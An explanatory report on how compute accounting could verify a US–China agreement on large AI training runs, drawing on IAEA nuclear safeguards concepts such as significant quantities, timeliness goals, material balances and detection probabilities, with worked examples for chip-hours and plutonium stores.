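# Significant quantities and slow or sudden diversion in accounting for AI compute

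## Why an agreement on AI would need to account for compute

Compute accounting is a proposed way to check an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). The owners of AI chips would declare how many they hold and what those chips did, and an outside body would check that the declarations are true and complete. Training a large AI model takes so much compute, the arithmetic that the chips carry out, that a hidden effort should leave a gap in the accounts. The idea comes largely from nuclear safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian uranium and plutonium into weapons. Nuclear accounting has a defined target, the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material that could be enough for one bomb. Nobody has agreed on such a target for compute, and as of late November 2026 no AI agreement with this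 kind of accounting was in force.

### A bargain to declare training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sets out a deliberately demanding case between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance, and accept monitoring of, every training run that uses more than a specified quantity of computation on the chips the agreement covers. (A training run is the process, often months long, in which thousands of chips adjust a model's internal numbers using a large body of data.) The agreement would set no caps, so both countries could go on building larger models, but each would have warning of the other's large runs. Daley concedes that the bargain works only while neither side expects a small lead to become permanent, because a government that expected this would have little reason to give its rival notice.

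AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat under joint control would receive a narrow set of these records, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring data, and ask for access when they didn't match. Such a body is an inspectorate, and the state or company it checks is the inspected party.

The inspectorate must examine the runs it hears about and also establish that no undeclared run took place. It cannot observe the absence of a run directly, but it can infer it from how the chips were used. If every chip that could have done the work was demonstrably doing something else, the run did not happen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, the inspectorate verifies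 the register, and the data centre then shows that too few unverified chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) remain for a violation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chips are more practical to monitor than the other resources that go into a large model. Algorithms and training data take up little physical space. Electricity and water leave larger traces but have countless other uses, and skilled researchers do not spend all their time on large models. High-end AI chips are fairly specialized and, in the quantities that matter, physically bulky, so inspectors can monitor them without intruding on as much unrelated activity. Daley adds that a large training run tends to produce evidence before the model is finished, which a warning system needs. He also regards compute as a temporary proxy, because better algorithms get more capability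 out of the same computation and reasoning models can gain abilities by computing longer when they answer, without a new training run.

### The arithmetic of a training run

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s). The total for a run is its training compute, which laws such as the EU's AI Act already use as a trigger:

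**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time**

An AI chip is a processor that performs many such operations in parallel. The common yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of about 9.9×10^14 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. A cluster is a set of chips networked so they can work on one job. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a cluster delivers. It stays well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or each other.

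The reference cluster has 100,000 H100s at an assumed utilization of 40%. It delivers 100,000 × 9.9×10^14 × 0.4, or about 4×10^19 FLOP/s. Over a year, or about 3.15×10^7 seconds, that comes to 1.25×10^27 FLOP. The cluster is large but not unusual, since Baker and colleagues put frontier development near the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025.

| Running time of the reference cluster | Chip-hours | Training compute (FLOP) |
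|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.4 million | 3.4×10^24 |
| 30 days | 72 million | 1.0×10^26 |
| 90 days | 216 million | 3.1×10^26 |
| 1 year | 876 million | 1.25×10^27 |

If an agreement set its limit at 10^26 FLOP, for example, a forbidden run would need about 70 million chip-hours on H100s at this utilization. The inspected party would have to show that fewer than 70 million of its chip-hours lacked a verified explanation. The reference cluster uses that many in a month.

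Some of the four factors are easier to check than others. Inspectors can count chips and read a clock, but an agreement would have to specify which peak speed it meant, because figures for the same chip can differ by a factor of two. Baker and colleagues use 1.98×10^15 FLOP/s for an H100 in one of their cost estimates, twice the figure above. The higher number applies to 16-bit arithmetic when the chip may skip a fixed pattern of zeros, a shortcut that ordinary training does not use. Utilization is harder still to check, because it depends on the software and the job and has to be estimated. For the reference cluster, an error of five percentage points in utilization amounts to about 1.6×10^26 FLOP a year, more than the whole forbidden run in the example.

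### Two places to hide a run

An undeclared run needs chips from somewhere, and Baker and colleagues divide the possibilities in two. The inspected party can make undeclared use of declared clusters: the chips are on the books, but some of their hours go to work that nobody reported. Or it can use undeclared clusters, where the chips themselves are missing from the books. Those chips might stand in a secret facility, in an unreported part of a known data centre, or in small groups at many sites. (Baker and colleagues also provide for false descriptions of declared work and for honest declarations of something forbidden. Both concern activity that is already on the books.)

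The two routes require different evidence. To rule out undeclared use, an inspectorate has to learn something about what the chips were computing, which is the most sensitive information an AI company has. To rule out undeclared clusters, it has to know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart would find this out mainly by tracking chips through the supply chain, which is narrow. They would rely less on searching for secret buildings, which may be hard to find and which a cheater needs less if training can be distributed.

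Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each a largely independent means of detection that could in principle cover both routes:

- security features inside the AI chips, which log what the chips do;
- taps on the network between chips;
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

Only the last three layers, the human ones, could work soon. The paper predicts that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until much more research and testing has been done. How well the human layers would perform is uncertain, because that depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart also think most technical mechanisms are years away, but that physical inspection can often fill the gap if governments admit the inspectors.

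### Detection and false alarms

No measurement of a cluster will be exact, so an inspectorate works with probabilities. Diversion means taking compute, or nuclear material, away from its declared use. The detection probability is the chance that a diversion of a stated size raises an alarm. The false-alarm probability is the chance that an alarm goes off when nobody has diverted anything.

Suppose that every month the inspectorate estimates the percentage of the reference cluster's compute that declared work does not account for. For an honest operator the true figure is zero, and the estimates follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the inspectorate raises an alarm at any estimate above 2%, an honest operator will trigger a false alarm in about 2.3% of months. An operator who diverts 3% of the compute, the output of 3,000 chips, has an 84% chance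 of triggering an alarm in any given month. For a diversion of 1% the chance is only 16%, so a detection probability means little without the size of the diversion.

If the inspectorate lowered its alarm threshold to 1%, it would catch the 3% diversion 98% of the time, but honest operators would trigger the alarm in 16% of months. Across fifty such clusters with monthly checks, false alarms would rise from about 14 a year to about 95, and each one is a burden. Baker and colleagues suggest that responses start with a request for clarification and escalate through focused investigation and more intrusive access to, in extreme cases, a demand that the operator switch clusters off during the inquiry. No inspectorate would go through this process 95 times a year for false alarms.

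The two hiding places also have separate detection probabilities, and a rational violator picks the one where detection is less likely. If an inspectorate would notice undeclared use 95% of the time but a hidden cluster only 40% of the time, a violator who keeps to one route would choose the hidden cluster and be caught about 40% of the time, so money spent on raising the 95% is largely wasted.

How high the figures should be is partly a political question. Daley recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and the two numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept rather than a seismologist's estimate. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley expects the same dispute over compute, about how large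 an undeclared training run the inspectorate must be able to find, with what probability and how fast. Speed matters because finding the run after the model has been trained and copied would be too late to serve as a warning.

Better measurement can help settle disputes over compliance, but it can also expose sensitive information. To judge a run, an inspectorate may want to know how the chips are connected, how busy they are, what crosses the network and what the workload is. From the same data, a rival could learn how fast a state can mobilize its computing power and which sites do national-security work. The inspected party therefore shares less, which raises doubts about its compliance and leads the other side to ask for more. Daley proposes monitoring channels that separate evidence of compliance from everything else, but says that whether this can be done against a hostile state is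 conjecture.

### What carries over from nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards are the usual model because they already do this sort of work at scale. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. The logic of safeguards also fits AI. The IAEA checks whether a state's declarations are both correct and complete, and Baker and colleagues started from the same two questions in designing their own scheme.

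The objections are serious, but they don't all count against the same thing. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* argues that access to nuclear technology was restricted from the start, whereas AI is already part of daily life, and recommends civil aviation as a better guide. This counts against any attempt to control the use of AI in general, but has less force against an agreement on very large training runs, which need industrial sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues raise difficulties with inspection itself. The same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspection rules would need constant revision, since AI capabilities change over 6 to 24 months. Engineers qualified to inspect earn several times an IAEA salary in industry. Their review of 33 arms-control treaties also suggests that the joint secretariat in Daley's case would be unusual, because in bilateral treaties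 the parties supplied the inspectors themselves 95% of the time.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) provides a more detailed test. It assesses 24 of the IAEA's methods individually for technical, institutional, political and temporal feasibility, and discusses three at length. The ratings are one author's judgement of what could happen in the near term.

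The open-source database gets the highest rating. The IAEA runs a system that gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, tags them by country and facility, and passes them to analysts who confirm or discard each item. Independent researchers could build a similar system for AI without asking any government or company. Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States already send the IAEA trade data that they are not required to provide. AI companies publish documents about their models that could grow to include summaries of compute use, but voluntary reporting lasts only as long as the companies are willing.

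The physical inventory listing rates low, although it is the tool closest to accounting. A nuclear facility lists all its material by type, quantity, location and form, and the IAEA checks the list against its own measurements. A data centre could list its chips, servers and networking equipment in the same way. Krawec objects that no central body has the power to demand such a list. That objection is weaker for a US–China agreement, since the agreement would create the body. A hardware list would still address only half the problem, because it would show which chips a site holds but not what they computed. Many of the IAEA's other tools rely on physical measurement of nuclear material and translate much less directly to compute.

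### Diplomacy as of late November 2026

The two governments in Daley's case have begun to talk about AI, though not about counting compute. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that they would hold a regular dialogue and meet by November. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, they also agreed on a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents, but the experts VOA consulted did not expect talks on comprehensive governance. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the incident channel could work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

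After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement included this understanding. Counting chips could not verify it, because it concerns how AI is used in war. Trump's reported statements on regulation conflict. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relayed a report that he said both leaders want regulations, while VOA quoted him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

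In October a group of academics proposed a ten-year halt to producing chips that can train frontier models, but Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* observed that Washington and Beijing had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. The United Nations will hold an informal plenary on AI on 15 December, which Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes as preparation for a global dialogue in May 2027. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the unfinished business is tariffs, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

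## The significant quantity in nuclear safeguards

The IAEA plans its inspections around the significant quantity (SQ). The agency's 2022 safeguards glossary, cited in Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025), defines an SQ as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The figure includes material that a bomb-maker would unavoidably lose in the process. Moore notes that writers often incorrectly describe the SQ as the amount in one bomb or the minimum needed to make one.

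| Material | Class | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Direct-use | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | Direct-use | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | Direct-use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium (under 20%) | Indirect-use | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
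| Thorium | Indirect-use | 20 tonnes of thorium |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that readily sustains a chain reaction. It makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. Direct-use material can be made into an explosive without being enriched further or converted in a reactor. This class includes plutonium in spent reactor fuel, but a state would first have to separate it from intensely radioactive waste, so the IAEA puts irradiated direct-use material in a separate category. Indirect-use material, of which ordinary power-station fuel is the main example, must first be enriched or converted in a reactor.

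The two uranium values refer to the weight of uranium-235 in the material, a point that even officials get wrong. *Significant Quantities Rant* (Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper, 2012) criticizes a White House statement that 400 kg of highly enriched uranium was enough for 16 bombs, a figure that comes from dividing 400 by 25. Some of the uranium was much less enriched than weapons material. At an average enrichment of 36%, the full 400 kg would have contained 144 kg of uranium-235, or just under six SQs. The paper then applies another IAEA unit, the effective kilogram, which multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment, and arrives at about two SQs. However, the IAEA defines the SQ in kilograms of contained uranium-235, not effective kilograms, so the earlier figure of just under six is the correct one.

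### Neither a critical mass nor an allowance

A critical mass is the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction in a given arrangement. For uranium enriched to 90% and surrounded by a neutron reflector, Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues give a critical mass of 28 kg, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235, or one SQ. They call this a coincidence, and the figures for less enriched uranium support this. At 20% enrichment, the critical mass is about 400 kg of uranium, which contains 80 kg of uranium-235, but the SQ is still 25 kg of uranium-235.

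SQs of different materials also do not correspond to the same number of bombs. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, calculates that one SQ of uranium enriched to just below 20% would, after further enrichment, yield about 80 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which is three SQs of direct-use uranium.

Under the standard agreement with the IAEA, which dates from 1972, states that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Diverting any of it to a weapon is a violation, so a state that diverts 7 kg of plutonium breaks the agreement even though the significant quantity (SQ) is 8 kg. The agreement gives the IAEA the objective of "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities", but defines neither phrase. According to Cochran, the agency turned to a group of outside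 experts, who identified four values to set: the quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. In 1977 they delivered their estimates as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and explicitly not as requirements. The IAEA has used the same SQs ever since.

### From a quantity to an inspection schedule

The IAEA decides how often to inspect based on the conversion time rather than the SQ. The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal components of a weapon. The estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary plants, rehearsed the processes with substitute materials, and made and tested the rest of the bomb. They exclude the time for transport and final assembly.

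The detection time, which is the time available to detect a diversion before it has served its purpose, should then be about as long as the conversion time. From this the IAEA derives a timeliness goal for each category of material. Cochran gives these figures:

| Form of the material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
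| The same materials as compounds or unirradiated mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium and other indirect-use material | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The inspection goal for a facility has a quantity component and a timeliness component. The quantity component covers the work inspectors must do to conclude that nobody diverted an SQ or more over the accounting period, usually a year, and that the facility did not secretly produce or separate direct-use material. The timeliness component covers the visits during that period to rule out an abrupt diversion, the removal of a whole SQ in a single action.

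Suppose a store holds 800 kg of plutonium oxide in 400 sealed cans of 2 kg each. The SQ for plutonium is 8 kg, so the store contains 100 SQs, and a violator would have to empty four cans to obtain one SQ. Unirradiated plutonium oxide has a conversion time of one to three weeks, and its timeliness goal is one month. Inspectors therefore visit about twelve times a year and verify the whole inventory on one of those visits. If the same plutonium were still in spent fuel, they would visit about four times a year. For low-enriched uranium, the annual inventory verification could satisfy both the quantity and timeliness components of the inspection goal.

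The inspectors also need to know how much to check on each visit, and this depends on the detection probability they want. Say they measure a random sample of *n* cans and recognize any empty can in the sample. The chance that they miss all four empty cans is

**(400 − n)/400 × (399 − n)/399 × (398 − n)/398 × (397 − n)/397**

To bring this below 10%, they must measure 175 cans. A sample of that size has a 90% chance of detecting the loss of an SQ, a 68% chance of detecting the theft of two cans, and a 44% chance of detecting the theft of one. In a 1994 letter, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department made the same point, writing that the agency has some chance of detecting the diversion of any amount and that nothing special happens at 8 kg.

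Actual inspections differ from this scheme in several ways. Heinonen (2017), by a former head of IAEA safeguards, reports that the agency gives more weight to the quantity component when it evaluates its own performance. Where the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, it may apply longer timeliness goals, and it now draws up a separate plan for each state. NPEC's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, from a Washington non-profit, found that the detection goals had not changed in about fifteen years but were no longer applied everywhere. FDD (2017), from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reports that the newer system still has minimum goals for quantity and timeliness. The IAEA's annual implementation report no longer gives the results, so outsiders cannot use it to check how often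 the agency meets these goals.

The timeliness goals have a more basic weakness. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could make weapon components within ten days, while the next inspection might be another three weeks away. Cochran considers the estimate of seven to ten days reasonable. He compares it with 1945, when, by his reconstruction, Los Alamos took nine days or less to make the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb. He finds the one-month goal puzzling, and adds that inspections are often less frequent than the goals require because the IAEA lacks resources and member states resist.

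More frequent visits would help only up to a point. Even if the IAEA discovered a diversion of metal at once, ten days would hardly be enough for its staff to write a report, its board to consider it and the UN Security Council to act. Cochran concludes that states without nuclear weapons should be banned from holding an SQ of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not just required to account for it, because they can convert such material faster than other governments can respond.

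### Whether the values are too large

The best-known criticism of the SQs comes from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, Cochran and Paine (1995) called on the IAEA to cut the SQs for direct-use material to about an eighth of their values, or 1 kg of plutonium or uranium-233 and 3 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

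Cochran and Paine's technical argument starts from the Nagasaki bomb, which contained 6.1 kg of plutonium and exploded with a force of about 20 kilotons. An SQ of 8 kg fits a first bomb of that type, with about a quarter of the material set aside for losses. But they estimate that the same design with only 3 kg would have produced a one-kiloton explosion, and that a skilled designer could get one kiloton from 1 kg. They report that American designers tested devices with very small amounts of material as early as 1951. They also object to the allowance for losses, because a state can recover much of what it loses in processing. Because a state could take material from several facilities, they want the SQ set well below the minimum for one weapon.

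Few of their critics defended 8 kg on physical grounds. An IAEA spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994 that the agency had known for some time that its figures were too high. The physicist Richard Garwin, a longtime government adviser, thought the plutonium value should be lowered to 4 kg or perhaps somewhat less. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg, which Moore attributes to different assumptions about the adversary.

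Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, objected to a lower standard on technical grounds, calling it a "self-deluding mistake". He told the newspaper that experts could manage with less material but that terrorists might not be able to. His objection applies less to IAEA safeguards than to rules on theft, because the agency checks governments. Cochran and Paine point out that some of these governments, such as Japan's and Germany's, can draw on highly developed nuclear industries.

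How far the IAEA should cut its SQs depends partly on how small an explosion inspectors should worry about. The present values correspond to bombs of roughly 10 to 20 kilotons, according to Al Jazeera's *Iran nuclear deal* (2021). The article describes a simulation, done for NPEC, of a one-kiloton bomb detonated at ground level in five Middle Eastern cities. Estimated deaths ranged from 32,000 to 146,000 with most people indoors, and from 82,000 to 353,000 with most people outside. NPEC's director, Henry Sokolski, concluded that the IAEA should cut its SQs by more than half. The simulation supports counting a one-kiloton device as a nuclear weapon, but it cannot show how many states could build one with very little material on the first attempt.

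The critics have the stronger case on the physics, at least for plutonium. If the US government accepts that 4 kg can be enough, nobody can exclude a bomb made from 6 kg, and the IAEA's value does not fit its own definition. The reasons for keeping that value are mostly not about physics. In its 1994 reply to NRDC, the IAEA said that repeated reviews had found insufficient justification for a change after considering all factors, including the cost of safeguards.

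#### What a lower value would cost

Moore estimates that halving the value for plutonium to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often, with a huge effect on the budget of the IAEA, which is arguably always short of money. He reasons that inspectors must visit often enough to prevent the diversion of an SQ between two visits. This fits a plant where material builds up at a steady rate, because half the quantity accumulates in half the time. In the store with the 400 cans, the conversion time sets the interval, so visits would stay monthly. But a violator would need to empty only two cans, and to keep a detection probability of 90% the inspectors would have to measure 274 cans instead of 175, about 57% more. Inspection costs would rise in both cases. Kyd said in 1994 that the $68 million the IAEA then spent each year on inspecting facilities could easily double if the agency had to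 account for losses at lower levels.

Some plants could not meet a lower SQ through spending alone. Cochran and Paine describe a simplified fuel factory in which 15 kg of plutonium a year gets stuck in the equipment, where the operator can measure it only to within about 10%. After five years, 75 kg has built up and the uncertainty is 7.5 kg, close to the present SQ. With an SQ of 1 kg, the uncertainty would exceed the limit within the first year, and the IAEA would have to ask the operator to shut the plant and clean it out. They count this in favour of the lower SQ, because if the plant kept running for the other four years, a violator could hide another six bombs' worth of plutonium (at 1 kg each) in the uncertainty.

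The industry drew the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. Marilyn Meigs of BNFL Inc., the American subsidiary of a British company that separates plutonium from spent fuel, told the *New York Times* that refitting factories and vehicles to measure smaller quantities would be so expensive that nobody would do it. She accused NRDC of a hidden agenda to shut the business down. Cochran said openly that the world would be better off without trade in weapons-usable material, but his motive does not affect whether his estimates are right.

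#### Who decides

The values are also hard to change because the states that would pay for stricter inspections, and submit to them, have a say in setting the standard. "We are in the hands of our member states", Kyd said. Al Jazeera quotes Sokolski as expecting resistance from governments that already resent the current number of visits.

The IAEA's public defence has since shifted away from cost. Its spokesman Fredrik Dahl told Al Jazeera that although the SQs had not changed, the agency's methods could detect the diversion of smaller amounts in time. In the example of the cans, a sample designed to find 8 kg will often find 4 kg, but with a lower probability. Dahl gave no figures, so his claim can be true and still leave the critics unsatisfied. He also relied in part on the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that have accepted it. Sokolski replied that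 Iran, the country then under discussion, had not brought it into force.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the current values even if they are technically wrong. Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues find the NRDC argument convincing, at least in some contexts, but still regard the SQ as useful because governments have agreed on it and can apply it without settling how good a particular state's bomb designers are. An agency that adopted 1 kg without the money or instruments to match would miss its goals more often. Moore does not press for a new value either. He argues that the system has a gap if a state can divert enough material for a weapon without detection, and that governments need to acknowledge this gap and keep reviewing whether leaving the values unchanged has become too risky.

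### A claim that inspectors can test

Inspectors cannot prove that a state diverted nothing, but even a disputed SQ lets the IAEA say that if somebody had taken 8 kg or more from the store, the inventory check would have had a 90% chance of revealing it. Another government can examine the sampling plan and the instruments and decide whether it believes this. If it wants the same assurance for 4 kg, the inspectors can work out how many more cans they would have to open. An SQ for compute would have to make a claim of "no undeclared training run" testable in the same way.

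## Sudden and slow diversion, and the error that hides the slow kind

The inspectors in the plutonium store could count the cans, and they were uncertain only because they measured a sample instead of all 400. Their job is harder at a factory that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder. Nobody can measure loose material exactly, so a small theft looks like a small measurement error, and a violator can exploit this by taking a little at a time.

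An abrupt diversion takes a whole SQ in a single action, but the IAEA may also count a smaller removal as abrupt if it is a large fraction of the declared inventory. If a laboratory held 10 kg of plutonium and somebody took 6 kg in one night, the IAEA could treat this as abrupt even though the SQ is 8 kg. A protracted diversion removes declared material in small amounts that add up to an SQ over a material balance period, the time between two full stocktakings. To take 8 kg of plutonium over a year, a violator would need to remove about 154 g a week.

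Inspectors look for sudden diversion by checking the inventory between stocktakings. Slow diversion may leave nothing to see on any one visit, and the main evidence for it is in the accounts for the whole period.

### The material balance

At the end of each period the operator measures all the nuclear material in the plant and compares the result with the books. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

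**MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory**

The first three terms give the book inventory, the amount that should be there. Receipts include all increases, and shipments include all decreases, such as waste and radioactive decay. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in spent fuel, ships 7,900 kg of purified plutonium and discards 50 kg in waste. Its book inventory is then 350 kg. If the operator finds 320 kg, MUF is 30 kg, an apparent loss of nearly four SQs. A negative MUF would be an apparent gain.

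In a plant of this kind, MUF is hardly ever zero, even if everyone is honest. The plutonium arrives inside solid spent fuel, which the operator chops up and dissolves in acid. The operator calculates the amount of plutonium from the volume of the solution in a tank and the concentration in a few samples. Some plutonium stays behind as hold-up, the material that clings to pipes, filters and other equipment after a shutdown. The operator estimates most hold-up from models of the equipment and may recover some only when the plant is dismantled. Some plutonium also leaves in the waste, such as the chopped metal tubes that held the fuel, where instruments measure it poorly.

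#### Random and systematic error

Random and systematic measurement errors add up very differently over a year. A random error varies from one measurement to the next and is as likely to be too high as too low. A systematic error stays the same over a series of measurements, for example because an operator calibrated an instrument wrongly.

Say the 8,000 kg arrives in 100 batches of 80 kg. A random error of 1% is 0.8 kg per batch, but the errors partly cancel, so the total is uncertain by only √100 × 0.8, or 8 kg. If the instrument has a systematic error of 1%, every batch is wrong in the same direction and the total is off by 80 kg. Taking more measurements reduces only the random error. The operator can reduce the systematic error by measuring reference samples of known content, but some unknown bias always remains.

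Sigma-MUF is the standard deviation of MUF that these errors would produce if nobody took anything. When the errors in the four terms are independent, it follows from their squares:

**sigma-MUF = √(σ²opening + σ²receipts + σ²shipments + σ²closing)**

The largest error mostly determines the combined error. Errors of 75 kg in receipts, 27 kg in shipments and 3 kg in each inventory combine to about 80 kg. Measuring shipments perfectly would reduce this only to 75 kg, so the operator would do better to improve the measurement of receipts at the input tank.

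### The smallest loss that one test can find

Once the inspectorate knows sigma-MUF, it can choose an alarm threshold. If nobody has diverted anything, MUF follows a bell curve centred on zero, so a threshold of 1.645 sigma-MUF gives a false-alarm probability of 5%.

A diversion of size *M* moves the centre of the curve from zero to *M*. For the alarm to go off 95% of the time, the new centre must lie 1.645 sigma-MUF above the threshold, which is itself 1.645 sigma-MUF above zero:

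**detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × sigma-MUF ≈ 3.3 × sigma-MUF**

A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with an overall error of 1% would have a sigma-MUF of 80 kg, an alarm threshold of 132 kg and a detectable loss of 263 kg, or about 33 SQs.

| Plutonium taken over the year | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg (1 SQ) | 6% |
| 80 kg (10 SQs) | 26% |
| 132 kg (16 SQs) | 50% |
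| 263 kg (33 SQs) | 95% |

The test is nearly useless for detecting the loss of a single SQ, because the alarm is almost as likely to go off when nothing is missing. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*, since replaced, lists 20% as the "low" detection probability for planning samples. Here, a loss would have to reach 64 kg to have even that chance of being detected.

Changing the false-alarm probability makes little difference. The IAEA usually sets it at 5% or less, and at 1% the detectable loss rises to 318 kg. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, in his 2005 paper for NPEC, argues for raising it. He thinks that people who have accepted strict airport screening since the attacks of September 2001 would also accept more false alarms over plutonium. But even at a false-alarm probability of 20%, the inspectorate's chance of noticing the loss of one SQ (8 kg) would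 only rise to 23%. To detect that loss with 95% probability while keeping the false-alarm probability at 5%, the operator would have to cut the overall error from 1% to 0.03%.

### How well real plants measure

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made essentially this calculation in a 1990 paper. He applied it to Japan's Rokkasho plant, designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and assumed a 1% error in measuring the plant's input. The smallest detectable loss came to 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 SQs. This is slightly less than 263 kg because he used a lower throughput, about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium.

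The IAEA acknowledged that it could not reach its goal of one SQ at such plants. For a time it used the 3.3-sigma formula to set a more modest target for each plant, based on what measurement could achieve, but it had dropped that target from its inspection criteria by 1991. Lyman allows that dropping it might count as a return to a stricter standard, but suspects that it also hid an embarrassing number.

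The 1% figure deserves some suspicion too. It comes from a set of expected errors that the IAEA adopted in the 1970s from operating experience and still lists. The table gives these values, together with the annual throughput at which the detectable loss reaches one SQ. (For the two stores, this is the amount held.)

| Type of plant | Expected error | Throughput at which the detectable loss is 1 SQ |
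|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 11,400 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 7,600 kg of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 490 kg of plutonium |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 240 kg of plutonium |
| Separate scrap store | 4% | 61 kg of plutonium |
| Separate waste store | 25% | 10 kg of plutonium |

The uranium rows assume low-enriched uranium, which has an SQ of 75 kg of uranium-235. A factory making ordinary reactor fuel enriched to 4% could process about 190 tonnes of uranium a year before a single annual test became inadequate. A plant like Rokkasho is about thirty times too large for a single annual test.

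Lyman takes the unchanged 1% standard as a sign that measurement hardly improved between 1990 and 2005. This is weak evidence, because an official standard can go out of date while instruments improve. Optimists in 1990 already thought an error of about 0.3% was achievable. In the plant that separates 8 tonnes a year, that would cut the smallest detectable loss to 79 kg, which is much lower but still about ten SQs.

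Results from working plants are not obviously better than the standard. According to Cochran, the gap between books and measurements at reprocessing plants is typically 0.5–1% of throughput. At a pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 800 kg of plutonium, the gap would be 4 to 8 kg a year. He concludes that a state could divert an SQ without detection in about a year at such a plant, and in about a month at a plant ten times larger.

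"Without detection" is too strong for the pilot plant. If sigma-MUF is 8 kg, the annual test has a 26% chance of detecting the loss of one SQ, and if sigma-MUF is 4 kg, the chance is 64%. Cochran's argument is much stronger for the large plant. A violator who took 8 kg every month for a year would have 96 kg, or 12 SQs, and with a sigma-MUF of 80 kg the chance of an alarm would be only 33%. Tests that compare several periods can do better than this annual test.

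### Items, bulk material and defects

The IAEA treats material as being in item form when it consists of units that inspectors can identify individually, such as fuel assemblies or sealed cans. Bulk form covers liquids, gases, powders and large numbers of small pieces, such as fuel pellets, that nobody identifies one by one. In a store or power station that handles only items, MUF should be exactly zero. Any other result means that something is wrong, perhaps just a clerical mistake, and somebody has to investigate. The statistical test of MUF applies only to plants that handle bulk material. AI chips can be identified individually, like the cans, but the work they do over a year has to be measured or estimated, like plutonium in solution.

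Counting cans settles the matter only if each can contains what its label says. The IAEA therefore distinguishes three sizes of defect, or shortfall between the declared and the actual contents. In a gross defect, all or most of the material is gone. In a partial defect, a substantial fraction is missing, and in a bias defect only a small fraction. A violator could obtain 8 kg from the store of 400 cans, each declared to hold 2 kg, with any of the three:

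| Defect | What the violator takes | Cans affected |
|---|---|---|
| Gross | All 2 kg from each can | 4 |
| Partial | 1 kg from each can | 8 |
| Bias | 20 g from each can | 400 |

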